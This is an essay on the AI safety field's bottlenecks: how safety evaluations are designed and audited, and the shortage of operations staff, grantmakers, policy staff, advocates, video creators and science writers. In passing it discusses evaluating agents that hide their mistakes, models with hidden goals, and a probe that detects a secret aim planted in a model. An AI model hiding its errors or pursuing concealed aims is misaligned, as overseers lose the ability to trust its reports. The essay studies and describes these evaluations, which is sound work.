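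Anthropic has released two free tools that automate much of the work between defining the property and interpreting the result. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation. An AI auditor then holds long conversations with the model under test, playing its users and tools, and another model scores the transcripts. With Bloom, the researcher describes a behaviour, and the software generates scenarios meant to bring it out, runs them and measures how often it appears. A designer could use either tool to produce hundreds of variations on the lost customer records scenario.

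These tools make the quality of the definition matter more. If the researcher's description confuses hiding a mistake with failing to notice it, hundreds of scenarios may repeat the confusion, and the large sample will make the result look precise. The researcher also has to check the judge. Someone without much experience can do this by reading a sample of transcripts, if the definition is clear enough to apply.

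In a 2024 essay, Apollo used the term *evals gap* for the difference between the evaluations that exist and those that rigorous safety claims would require. Apollo argued that more people, money and time could close the gap. Its account of the problem is now partly out of date. Yu and colleagues have reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, so the number of benchmarks is less of a concern than their concentration on familiar risks. Apollo also cited SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that engineers had checked by hand to remove unsolvable problems. OpenAI has since abandoned both that benchmark and the successor it recommended.

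OpenAI says that flaws in tests are easier to detect than they were a short time ago, because AI agents can now inspect the tests and failed attempts in detail. Apollo's advertisement included a plan to automate much of the evaluation process, from thinking of evaluations to analysing the results. Apollo was also moving effort towards monitoring agents in use, as they take on longer tasks.

Evaluations also go out of date quickly. Pass rates on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A suite that takes six months to build and check may be useful for only about that long. Designers are therefore under pressure to publish before they finish checking.

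Another published benchmark may also add little if nobody uses it. The industry developers Li and colleagues interviewed did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied on user logs, feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). One developer did not know whether anyone had adopted the benchmark their team released. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they are a reason to ask who will use an evaluation before hiring people to build it.

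### Rare judgement or missing review

Many of the known errors look like the result of haste. The first public sample problem of FrontierMath, for example, contained a nonsensical formula that a careful mathematician could have caught. It seems that nobody reported it until *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* did. The problem's author agreed that the formula was nonsense but thought it too strong to say the same of the whole problem.

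The review of 210 safety benchmarks appears to contain a slip of this kind itself. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating how often users meet a harmful answer with the formula

(1 − refusal rate) × share of users' requests in that category

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The model refused 80.6% of test requests in the violence and extremism category, which accounts for 0.79% of real requests, and 84.8% of those in the sexual content category, which accounts for 5.93%. Per 1,000 real requests, the formula gives about 1.5 harmful answers involving violence and extremism and 9 involving sexual content. The published table has 11.5 and 1.2, which puts violence and extremism ahead of sexual content. The idea behind the formula is sound, and a colleague could have caught the mistake by redoing the arithmetic.

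However, flaws can also survive review. Three engineers checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 faulty ones still got through. If three reviewers each miss a flaw half the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one flaw in eight. Some flaws are also very hard to spot by reading, because a reviewer who sees only a description and its test may never think of the correct solution that the test would reject. After a model has failed a problem 64 times, reviewers can examine its rejected solutions and may find that one is correct.

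Better procedures could improve evaluation design without requiring people of rarer ability. Designers can run trial versions, read the failures and pay reviewers to look again. The reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro audit were experienced software engineers trained in the benchmark's goals and the common kinds of error. OpenAI asked them to form their own judgement before looking at the automated analysis. Many organisations could copy this if they had the time and money.

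Judgement matters more when the designer chooses the property to measure and decides what the result means. Audits rarely count errors at these steps, because an auditor usually accepts the stated property and checks whether each task tests it. The available error counts therefore make evaluation design look more like a problem of checking than it is. A comparison between two models may still come out right when 30% of the tasks are broken, but fixing every task will not help if they measure the wrong property.

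Errors of this kind appear to be common. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, different benchmarks gave contradictory rankings of the same agents. Some of the contradictions may come from broken tasks, but designers are probably also measuring different things and calling all of them safety, which better proofreading would not fix.

Part of this judgement is teachable. Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of steps for designers, which include stating what the definition leaves out, measuring its components separately and studying the cases where models fail. A competent researcher who followed it would avoid many of the errors in the 445 benchmarks. But even with a reminder to define harm, the designer has to find a definition that captures what people are worried about. That ability is close to research taste, which employers find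 hard to teach.

Ngo adds that an evaluation should lead to a useful response, and that people often propose evaluations without knowing what action the results should trigger. If the company has not decided what it would do about an agent that hides 12% of its mistakes, deciding may be more valuable than measuring the rate to the nearest percent. Even specialists find this difficult. When Apollo tested OpenAI's o1-preview model in 2024, it considered the results noteworthy but struggled to draw clear conclusions or give the developers concrete recommendations.

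## Running organisations and coordinating people

In April 2026, Topaz and co-authors argued that AI safety organisations have more trouble filling operations posts than research posts. This is surprising because operations work looks ordinary. Most cities have plenty of people who can keep accounts, hire staff or organise a conference, and very few who can tell whether an AI system has a hidden goal.

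They counted about 300 fellows in seven programmes for other kinds of work, compared with the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026. They also reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies can attract hundreds of applicants, but often no more than five meet the main requirements, and sometimes none do.

Topaz and the co-authors run training programmes, and they used the same article to announce the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists run by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation. Their applicant figures come from their own hiring and from what organisations in their networks told them. They do not name those organisations or say how many vacancies they looked at. Their work makes them well placed to notice a shortage of generalists, but they also benefit if funders believe there is one.

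The fellowship figures alone do not show a shortage. There are seven or eight research fellows for every other fellow, while Topaz and co-authors put the workforce at roughly ten researchers for every non-researcher. On those numbers, the programmes train a slightly higher proportion of non-researchers than the present mix of jobs requires. The training looks heavily skewed towards research only if the true ratio is closer to two to one, as the 2025 head count suggests. However, the 300 also include journalists, start-up founders and people heading for government. Topaz and co-authors estimate that the existing routes into field-building lead to only five to ten hires a year.

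The applicant figures are more striking, but they do not show what the rejected applicants lacked. To count as qualified, an applicant had to be competent, committed to the mission and familiar with AI safety. Suppose 400 people apply, of whom 30% are competent, 30% are committed and 10% know the field. If these qualities are independent, about four people have all three, although 120 are competent. About four would also qualify if 3% were competent, 60% were committed and half knew the field. If the employer did not require knowledge of the field, 36 applicants would qualify in the first case but only about seven in the second.

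Among non-research posts, Topaz and co-authors mainly looked at those that require more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides. Their figures therefore do not cover the many posts an outsider could fill straight away.

### Specialist operations and programme work

Topaz et al. distinguish two kinds of operations. Specialist operations, which they call "hard ops", include finance, law and personnel. Programme work, or "soft ops", includes running fellowships, finding and developing staff, and posts that combine several jobs. An organisation can usually hire an experienced accountant who knows nothing about AI, but they say programme work requires *context*, a working knowledge of AI safety's problems, organisations and priorities.

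A fellowship's programme manager needs a view about which research matters and which mentors are good, and a career in event management doesn't provide one. For example, a manager with one place left may have to choose between a strong programmer who wants to study how models work internally, where five fellows already share two mentors, and a weaker programmer who wants to work on containing models that disobey instructions, where a good mentor has no fellows. The accountant doesn't need such a view, because they can pay the stipend whoever is chosen.

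One co-author added, as a personal view, that programme managers in small organisations face strategic decisions like this every week, and that people without context tend to get them wrong. Larger organisations can divide the work more finely, so some of their programme staff need much less context.

A reader with management experience replied that small organisations could divide the work too. When this reader manages the development of a training course, a subject expert writes the content and the reader handles deadlines, staff, budget and quality. Similarly, a senior researcher could choose the last fellow and leave everything else to a manager. But that takes up the time of senior researchers, who are also in short supply.

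Some outsiders get jobs in specialist operations. Joping Chai, Apollo Research's people and operations manager, came from outside the AI safety community after working for the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the listing for a 2026 panel discussion. This fits the distinction, since Topaz and the co-authors think personnel is one of the functions outsiders can perform.

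### Four explanations for the empty posts

Programme posts could stay empty for several reasons, and each would call for a different remedy.

| Explanation | What employers would see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is rare | Few people do the job well even after learning the field | A wider search and higher pay |
| Applicants lack context | Capable newcomers make poor decisions at first, then improve | Training, or jobs that need less context |
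| There is no career path | Capable people already in the field choose research instead | Junior posts, better pay and more recognition |
| Employers recruit from a closed circle | Capable outsiders never hear of the post or fail the first screening | Different advertising and selection |

The best evidence for the lack of a career path comes from people already interested in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that IAPS, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied to help run the fellowship. Most students in Kairos's programme for organisers of university AI safety groups have gone on to pursue research, even though their experience suited them to field-building.

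The IAPS comparison is a little unfair, because it compares all the applicants for the fellowship with only the qualified applicants for the job. The guide is also not fully independent, since it repeats figures from Kairos and Constellation, and Topaz gave feedback on it. But its explanation is plausible. The typical technical job pays more than the typical field-building job, and published research counts for more with employers outside AI safety, so someone who could do either has good reasons to choose research.

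The Generator Residency drew about 1,500 applications for 15 to 30 places, so plenty of people will apply for generalist work when it comes with training and a stipend. It is unknown how many of the applicants would have been good at it.

### How long it takes to learn the field

In 2026, two people who were trying to move into AI safety interviewed staff at several AI safety organisations about hiring. Several interviewees said that a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety for most generalist posts in weeks. Professional judgement and outside contacts take years or even decades to acquire. If the interviewees are right, employers who insist on prior knowledge of AI safety are selecting for the part of the job that is easiest to learn. The interviewers heard of one senior professional who started with no experience of AI safety, learned enough in weeks and made their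 organisation much more efficient.

The co-author who defended the need for context disagreed. In his experience, newcomers can take months to learn enough for core work, and many never do, so hiring them is expensive and risky. A former head of AI Safety ANZ, a small organisation in Australia and New Zealand, also doubted that weeks would be enough unless the newcomer got a lot of individual teaching. This commenter warned that people in AI safety have very different worldviews, and that anyone who has reduced those views to a few bullet points has not understood them.

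Part of the disagreement may be about what a newcomer has to know. A good manager can probably learn the main organisations, technical terms and funders in three weeks. Learning to judge which of two research programmes deserves a new office takes much longer, and specialists with ten years' experience still disagree about such questions. An events manager may need only the first kind of knowledge, but a fellowship director needs both.

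*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews what people have published about hiring in the field. Its author had worked in AI safety for only four months when it appeared, which suggests that a newcomer can do useful work within months. But the author had previously organised an effective altruism community and had a place on a six-month fellowship, with a mentor and time to study the field. The author also warned that inexperience might have led to mistakes.

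Newcomers may also learn slowly because nobody has written down what they need to know. One interviewee joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to find out. Newcomers to such an organisation take months to acquire context, but better records would have prevented some of the delay.

Both sides could be right about how long learning takes and still disagree about whether to hire outsiders. Suppose a newcomer needs four months to become useful and half of newcomers fail. An employer who tries them one at a time will take eight months, on average, to find one who succeeds. That is worthwhile if the post would otherwise stay empty for two years, but not if a colleague can recommend somebody suitable next week.

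### What happens to experienced applicants

The same interviewers later spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field, and to seven people who led organisations or helped them find staff. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, technology, policy and communications. Most came forward after reading the first set of findings, which described a hiring problem, so people who had found work easily were probably less likely to take part. The interviews are good evidence that certain obstacles exist, but not of how common they are.

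Some of the obstacles suggest that the field favours people who already belong to it. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested whether candidates had attended the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the right vocabulary. A manager who has worried about AI for years but never met anyone in the field could fail such a test. Three organisations said they found it hard to judge credentials from elsewhere. A reader with more than twenty years in public health, mostly in government, said several people in AI safety had dismissed government employees as too rigid, even though public health staff often have to act quickly on poor information.

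Other accounts suggest that the necessary ability is rare, or at least hard for employers to see. In one organisation's work trials, candidates with impressive operational careers did surprisingly badly, while a candidate with a less relevant background did very well by setting sensible priorities, working thoroughly and using independent judgement. But a hiring manager reported that at least 20 applicants in each round looked ready for the next stage. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that often no more than five qualify, unless many of those 20 would also have failed a work trial.

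Trying to get into the field takes time and money, which drives people away whatever their ability. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team. Seven of the professionals could no longer justify the time or money. Those who keep trying will tend to have savings or a partner's income, which has little to do with how well they would run an organisation.

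Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes one such attempt in detail. A freelance web designer, she had spent six months treating her paid work as a side project. She redesigned the events page of one AI safety website and rebuilt all of another, both without pay. She also took courses, went to a conference and local events, and asked for careers advice. Several people told her that the field needed her skills. By June she had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work.

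One reader replied that if organisations were desperate for generalists, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to become one, and that the field is at most short of highly skilled generalists. Marais may also be unlucky in her profession, since a small organisation needs a new website only every few years. Her case is therefore better evidence of an unclear career path than of employers rejecting someone they need.

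Ben West, who hires generalists, explained in the same discussion why he finds it hard to advertise for skilled people. If he puts "senior" in the title, talented young people may not apply. If he invites anyone who can do a certain task, he mostly tests their confidence, and if he requires that they have already done it, he rules out people who could learn. Asking trusted acquaintances to recommend someone very good works well, but then he never hires from outside his circle. Hiring can therefore become closed to outsiders even if nobody prefers insiders, because employers cannot recognise ability in strangers.

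Employers may also be looking in too few places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that, apart from effective altruism organisers, there are almost no pools of people outside the field with field-building experience. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no job title or professional network. Another reader found the claim astounding and pointed to the environmental movement, trade unions, churches and voter registration campaigns, which employ tens of thousands of organisers. Difficulty in finding these people is no reason to think their ability is rare.

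Some outsiders do get in, such as the former school principal in Abu Dhabi who wrote *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* and moved into a full-time AI safety job over about a year. A school principal already has to manage staff, parents and a budget, so this person mostly had to learn the context of the new field. This is only one success, and we don't know from it how many other principals tried.

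For junior programme posts, this evidence points more to missing context and the lack of a career path than to rare ability. For senior operations posts, however, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organisations want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment. Few people have both qualities, though neither is rare alone, and it takes years to turn a committed junior into an experienced manager.

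80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, written in January 2026 after a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, was more welcoming to outsiders. It suggested that someone who has managed and expanded a team of thirty or more could make a big difference at a leading organisation even with little direct experience of AI. This puts management experience ahead of familiarity with the field, at least for executives, who can rely on colleagues for technical advice. However, the article only encourages such people to apply, which carries less risk than hiring them.

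### Research managers

A research manager helps researchers plan and finish their work. In a typical week, a manager might meet eight researchers separately, notice that one has spent a month on an experiment that no longer matters, settle a dispute over who should be named first on a paper, and find more computing time for a project about to miss its deadline.

80,000 Hours says that a good research manager often does not need to be a great researcher. Project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do well, provided they have some familiarity with AI safety research. The posts are hard to fill partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. This reason supports the career path explanation because it concerns people's preferences rather than their ability.

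Much of the job can be taught, including how to run a useful meeting, break a project into stages and give criticism that a researcher can act on. It is harder to teach someone to tell whether a researcher is stuck because the question is difficult or because it is a bad question. A manager without a research background can often notice that something is wrong and ask a senior researcher to look.

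This division of labour could ease the shortage of supervisors that MATS found. If a newcomer needs four hours of help a week and half of it concerns planning, motivation and deadlines, a research manager can provide that half. A senior researcher with eight hours a week can then supervise four newcomers instead of two. The gain depends on how much of the help can be separated from the research. Staff in the first set of 2026 interviews disagreed about this. One thought even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, and another thought seniority mattered more because the rest could be learned in weeks.

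### Grantmakers

A grantmaker decides which people and projects a foundation should fund. In one week, a grantmaker might study a proposal, call people who have worked with the applicant, advise an organisation whose director has resigned, and look for someone to start a project that nobody has proposed. At Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, grants usually come from the staff's own research rather than from applications, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin counts 184 grants from the foundation's main AI fund in 2025 and estimates that about 30 of the foundation's grant staff focus on AI safety. That is roughly six grants per person a year, which leaves a lot of time for work other than reading proposals.

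Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, estimates that only about 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving extended a deadline for grantmaking posts because too few people had applied. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an article about those vacancies, the writer Scott Alexander recalled asking Hazell why foundations did not hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for charities. Hazell had answered that foundations needed relatively senior people focused on AI safety, perhaps with six or more years of work experience.

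Hazell's own career is a counterexample, because Coefficient Giving gave him his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school. Jake Mendel, a colleague there, has also said that even junior grantmakers can help develop the foundation's technical strategy. If Hazell meant six years in AI safety itself, very few people would qualify, whatever their abilities, because the field is young and only about 400 people worked in it in 2022.

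Sources disagree about how much experience helps grantmakers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that, beyond a basic knowledge of the field, success depends on the ability to judge people and projects, and that experience as an investor, manager or recruiter helps. A governance grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* thought it was usually better to hire a young person who shares the foundation's values than an experienced outsider. The grantmaker argued that political advocacy teaches people less than expected, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked.

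This argument applies to grantmakers too. If nobody can tell which advocacy succeeded, foundations will struggle to tell which grants were wise or to show that their young recruits are any good, and young grantmakers will learn slowly. The person making the argument had started in grantmaking early, and so had some reason to believe it.

Parts of the job are easy to teach, such as checking a budget, taking references and explaining a decision in writing. Better procedures could make more of it teachable. One critic complains that AI safety funders judge most governance proposals informally, without written criteria. With written criteria, a new grantmaker could score twenty old proposals and compare the scores with those of experienced colleagues. This would show where their judgments differ, although the experienced colleagues might also be wrong.

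The growth of some teams suggests that suitable people are not extremely rare. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. The limit on growth may be how many newcomers a team can train at once. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that much of Coefficient Giving's success in finding people to start new organisations has come from people outside its immediate networks, who went on to build large organisations. This is some of the best evidence that a wider search can work, although founders and grantmakers do different jobs.

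### Policy staff

A policy specialist might spend a week comparing two drafts of a bill, writing a two-page memo on how reliably companies can test for dangerous capabilities, and meeting legislative staff from both parties. Some of this is ordinary professional work. People can learn how an agency makes rules, how to write a memo that a busy official will read, and enough about AI to explain a test result correctly. They learn some of it best inside government, so employers often expect an internship.

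Political timing is harder to teach. A specialist has to judge whether a compromise is the best offer available or whether waiting three months would bring a better one. A course also can't replace the several years of accuracy and discretion that earn the trust of a legislator's adviser.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy work. Several accepted fewer people than they had room for despite receiving plenty of applications. The paper suggests that too few applicants met the basic requirements. But the programmes may also have rejected suitable people by mistake, as research fellowships do, or left places empty rather than accept candidates they had doubts about.

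Very little public evidence exists about what policy organisations need, and the most detailed survey the review found dates from 2023. Newer, unpublished information suggests they need people who understand both technology and policy, as well as experienced political operators. The first group may be small because few people train in both subjects, but any capital city has plenty of experienced political operators. If AI safety organisations cannot hire them, it is probably because these operators know little about the field, have never heard from anyone in it or have better offers.

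## Outreach, writing and public advocacy

Almost anyone can call a legislator to ask for a bill on AI, though few people can draft one. Outreach may succeed because many people take part, because one book or video reaches a very large audience, or because the speaker holds a position that makes others listen. Each of these takes a different kind of ability, and explaining technical research to outsiders takes yet another.

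### Calls, letters and volunteers

Some of the best evidence that ordinary people can influence legislators comes from a campaign against school bullying. In 2011 a Michigan coalition wanted the state to require every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly chose which state legislators would hear from constituents about the bill. A consulting firm telephoned voters, read them a short description and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. The voters only had to give their names and urge the legislator to support the bill.

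In an experiment, state legislators assigned to receive calls from constituents were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill than those in the control group. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, but the larger numbers had no greater effect. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that a handful of calls may be enough because state legislators hear from so few people on most subjects.

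If so, the first few people to call a legislator add a lot and the sixtieth adds almost nothing. A campaign with 660 volunteers could expect to gain three times as many extra votes by having 22 of them call each of 30 legislators as by having 66 call each of ten, provided the volunteers lived in the right districts. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from extra calls.

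*Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of such evidence, also describes an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, in which about three messages per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 percentage points. Each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, which may explain why so few messages had a large effect.

Changing the result of one vote takes an estimated 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in the US Congress, according to the review. These figures are very uncertain, with a range for Michigan of 6,200 to 130,000. The model also treats every message as equally useful, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that extra calls had no additional effect.

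Professional lobbyists did no better in the one set of studies that the review cites, four field experiments in which their meetings had no significant effect on legislators' positions. These results give no reason to think that only professionals can influence a vote. They also don't show that professional skill is useless, because only three lobbyists took part and they met each legislator just once or twice, whereas lobbyists usually rely on long relationships.

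These results may not carry over to AI. Bergan expects calls to matter less on well-publicised and polarising issues, and AI gets far more attention than a state bill on bullying. The Michigan callers also asked for a vote on a specific bill. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), offers a standard letter that expresses general concern about extinction, which a legislator can agree with and still do nothing. Legislators may also discount form letters as AI systems get better at writing persuasive ones.

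Most of what is known about volunteers in AI safety comes from the groups that organise them. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, says in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it has built groups in more than 15 countries on $600,000 since 2023, and that 300 people joined its largest protest, in London. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that a conference in June 2025 trained about 60 volunteers, and that the German group later organised a petition signed by 150 professors.

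PauseAI Australia says volunteers' emails and a question at a public meeting prompted five politicians to sign a statement on superintelligence in December 2025. The group reached 70 newsletter subscribers the following month, so this was a good result for such a small group, although some of the politicians might have signed anyway. It also lists the government's announcement of an AI safety institute as progress towards its goals, but a group that size is unlikely to have been the main cause.

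The volunteers do not seem to be unusually gifted campaigners. One, who works in IT automation, says in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that they feel "unsuited" to advocacy in temperament and skill. Their chapter gives newcomers sample emails and compares the replies that different versions get. An experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting with a politician, or go in their place. With this help, people who would probably have given up on their own can do useful work.

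Large numbers are hard to reach, however. PauseAI UK says that its protests double in size every seven months, and imagines a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to respond. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* questioned the arithmetic, since at that rate protests that started with 300 people in early 2026 would reach about 10,000 in early 2029 and a million only in late 2032.

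ControlAI relies more on paid staff, and had fewer than 15 when it reported its results. According to its *2025 Impact report*, the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in just over a year and persuaded over 110 UK lawmakers to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. The group also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

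By May 2026 there were 125 supporters, including 93 at Westminster, or roughly one in fifteen members of the two houses. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which takes its figures from the group, says the staff used "almost nothing but cold outreach", meaning they approached politicians without an introduction. This suggests that persistence and a clear briefing can make up for a lack of connections. But politicians who agree to a meeting about AI are probably interested already, and signing a statement requires little of them.

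ControlAI also reports that over 30,000 people have used its online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers. Even if all those messages had gone to Congress in support of a single bill, they would have had only about an 8% chance of changing the result, according to the model in *Writing Your Representatives*.

Some people in the field worry that amateur advocacy does harm. Fanatical, overconfident or jargon-filled messages may put off funders and make enemies of people who would otherwise have ignored the subject. The groups' lists of successes don't show how often this happens, because a politician who finds an email absurd seldom writes back to explain why. But organisers can reduce the risk with scripts, training and a narrow request. ControlAI says that it talks to lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words", so blunt language does not repel all of them.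 Not contacting politicians is also risky, because they will form opinions about AI from whoever does talk to them.

### Books, scenarios and videos

Unlike a phone call, which reaches one office, a video can reach millions of people with no extra effort from its maker. Audience sizes are very unequal, however. Three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war account for about 12 million of the roughly 17 million views on the YouTube channel of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit.

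In September 2025, Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to measure how much attention different channels get for their money. Chen works for Manifund, a funding platform that has paid for such videos, so he has an interest in the subject. The two estimated the number of *quality-adjusted viewer-minutes*:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

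Qa is the importance of the audience, set at 1 for a random person in the world. Qf is how well the video conveys a worthwhile message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm measures how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. They divided the result by the net cost of the videos, which includes the creators' unpaid time and subtracts income from advertising and sponsors.

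For example, if 100,000 people each watch a third of a ten-minute video, they watch about 333,000 minutes. With Qa at 4, Qf at 0.5 and Qm at 0.75, that becomes 500,000 adjusted minutes, or 100 per dollar if the video cost $5,000. Raising Qa to 12, the value Chen and Abramovitch gave Miles's audience, triples the result even though the number of viewers stays the same.

They concluded that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar spent paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about ten. A reader of the forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, recalculated the results without the quality factors. The last column below combines views per dollar and minutes watched per dollar, each relative to the average channel.

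| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| FLI podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

By views alone, the TikTok account ranks first and does 217 times as well as the worst account. When minutes are also counted, the TikTok account falls to fifth, and the best account does about 26 times as well as the worst.

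Some of the spread comes from bad data. The FLI figure uses views for the institute's whole channel, but Trazzi pointed out that the podcast had only about a million views, which would give it 2 views per dollar instead of 35. Chen and Abramovitch estimated that Trazzi's own TikTok account produced 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, while he calculated 389. Abramovitch insisted on counting Trazzi's unpaid weeks as a cost, which brought Trazzi's figure down to 160. Miles thought Chen and Abramovitch had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12, partly because they left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computing channel. Errors this large make the ranking of neighbouring channels unreliable.

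Critics also questioned whether minutes watched are a useful measure. One critic would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour, because the most important points come first. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but would prefer five or six million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. He doubted that anyone had ever acted because of a one-minute video.

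Data on what viewers do would help settle this. Trazzi described a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged viewers throughout to email their representatives. It had about 80,000 views and led to some 2,000 emails. A polished film that ControlAI made with Rational Animations had about 1.4 million views but led to fewer emails, according to Trazzi. The film may still have influenced people in ways nobody recorded, such as a career change years later.

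Even accurate figures would not show how much of the difference comes from ability. The comparison leaves out people who started a channel and gave up. AI in Context owed its place to one very successful video, and a member of its team expected the next one to do less well. Access to an existing audience also matters. Miles estimates that people have spent about 97 million minutes watching his Computerphile videos, twice as long as they have spent watching those on his own channel.

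Funders can pay for many cheap attempts and then give more to those that work. They may not need to predict who will succeed, because audience figures arrive within weeks, whereas a scientist's citations take years. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offers twenty people three months of paid, full-time work on videos and podcasts. If each has a 5% chance of building a large audience, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Funding many attempts is a sensible way to look for talent when results are heavy-tailed, although most of the fellows may reach few people.

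Original material may be scarcer than people who can present it. *AI 2027*, a written scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people, was the basis for videos on several channels and for many interviews. The video creators needed skill to make it watchable, but they didn't have to invent the forecast. Suzy Shepherd, by contrast, wrote and directed her own short film about superintelligence, *Writing Doom*, which had about 507,000 views and won a $20,000 prize. If the prize covered her costs, the film got about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality, so one person with a good script can compete with well-funded teams.

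Some researchers think wide outreach is mostly wasted, at least as a way to find other researchers. One argues that people who need a softened message, or need to see others join first, can rarely think clearly about the problem. Another says that none of the people they most respect needed outreach to get involved, but also praises Yudkowsky's *Sequences*, a long series of online essays, as still producing benefits. People who joined because of those essays did need outreach, in the form of serious writing that anyone could find.

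The argument also overlooks able people who never heard a good case for the work or never acted on it. One early contributor read a novel about dangerous AI in 1994 and became worried, but went into cryptography because they assumed plenty of smarter people would deal with the problem. The researcher who now wants to reach only the very best admits needing a lot of reassurance from others before joining. These examples are a reason not to weaken the case for the work, but they don't justify sharing it with only a few people. The objection does not apply to legislators, who can vote usefully without being able to do research.

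### Who is speaking

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with more than 1,100 signatures at launch. Signing takes a minute and no skill. ControlAI's tools had already helped far more people contact their lawmakers, but the signatories of this letter worked for the companies building the technology. Critics could not easily dismiss the signatories as outsiders who didn't understand it, and the signatories had something to lose by annoying their employers.

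Many of the signatories probably have rare technical ability, which helped them get their jobs, but they did not need it to sign. An equally able university researcher's signature would have carried less weight. Extra signatures also lose value quickly. If 300 engineers at a company have signed, one more changes little, but the signature of its head of research could make news.

A person's position can also give weight to work that volunteers do. In August 2025, members of PauseAI UK emailed their MPs to ask them to sign PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which calls on Google DeepMind to honour its safety commitments. Sixty-three parliamentarians from more than ten parties signed it, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. The volunteers only had to write emails, but the letter would have attracted much less attention with 63 of their own names on it.

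*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, as leading the campaign for that recognition through ControlAI. Berger can question ministers in the chamber, which ControlAI's staff cannot do, however well they argue. People with this access are scarce mainly because the Commons has a fixed number of seats and entry to the Lords is restricted.

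The audience's position also matters. Chen and Abramovitch suggest that Qa could reach a billion for a video watched only by the US president. Chen wanted to include the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in their comparison because heads of state listen to him, but Abramovitch thought too few of his episodes were about AI safety. Even the callers in Michigan relied on their position, since they could vote for or against the legislator they called.

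### Explaining research to other people

Wentworth, who wanted the field to recruit people at the level of physics postdocs, has also written that many alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at explaining their results. Even those who do it fairly well need a lot of time, which delays their next results.

Researchers can often leave the explanation of their work to someone else. Suppose a researcher would need 80 hours to write a clear account of a new method, but a writer could produce it with six hours of the researcher's help. The writer would save the researcher 74 hours without being able to do the research. A person of fairly ordinary technical ability can therefore contribute a lot if they write well and the researcher's time is scarce.

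A writer who explains research still has to understand what a result means. Suppose researchers train a model to pursue a secret aim and report that a probe detects the aim 95% of the time. Summarizing this as "Scientists can now tell when an AI is lying" would be easy to read but wrong. The writer does not need to know how to build the probe, but has to notice that the researchers planted the aim themselves, so the experiment does not show how often models develop secret aims on their own. The writer should also ask whether the probe works on other models, and know that it needs access to a model's internal activations, which most outsiders do not have.

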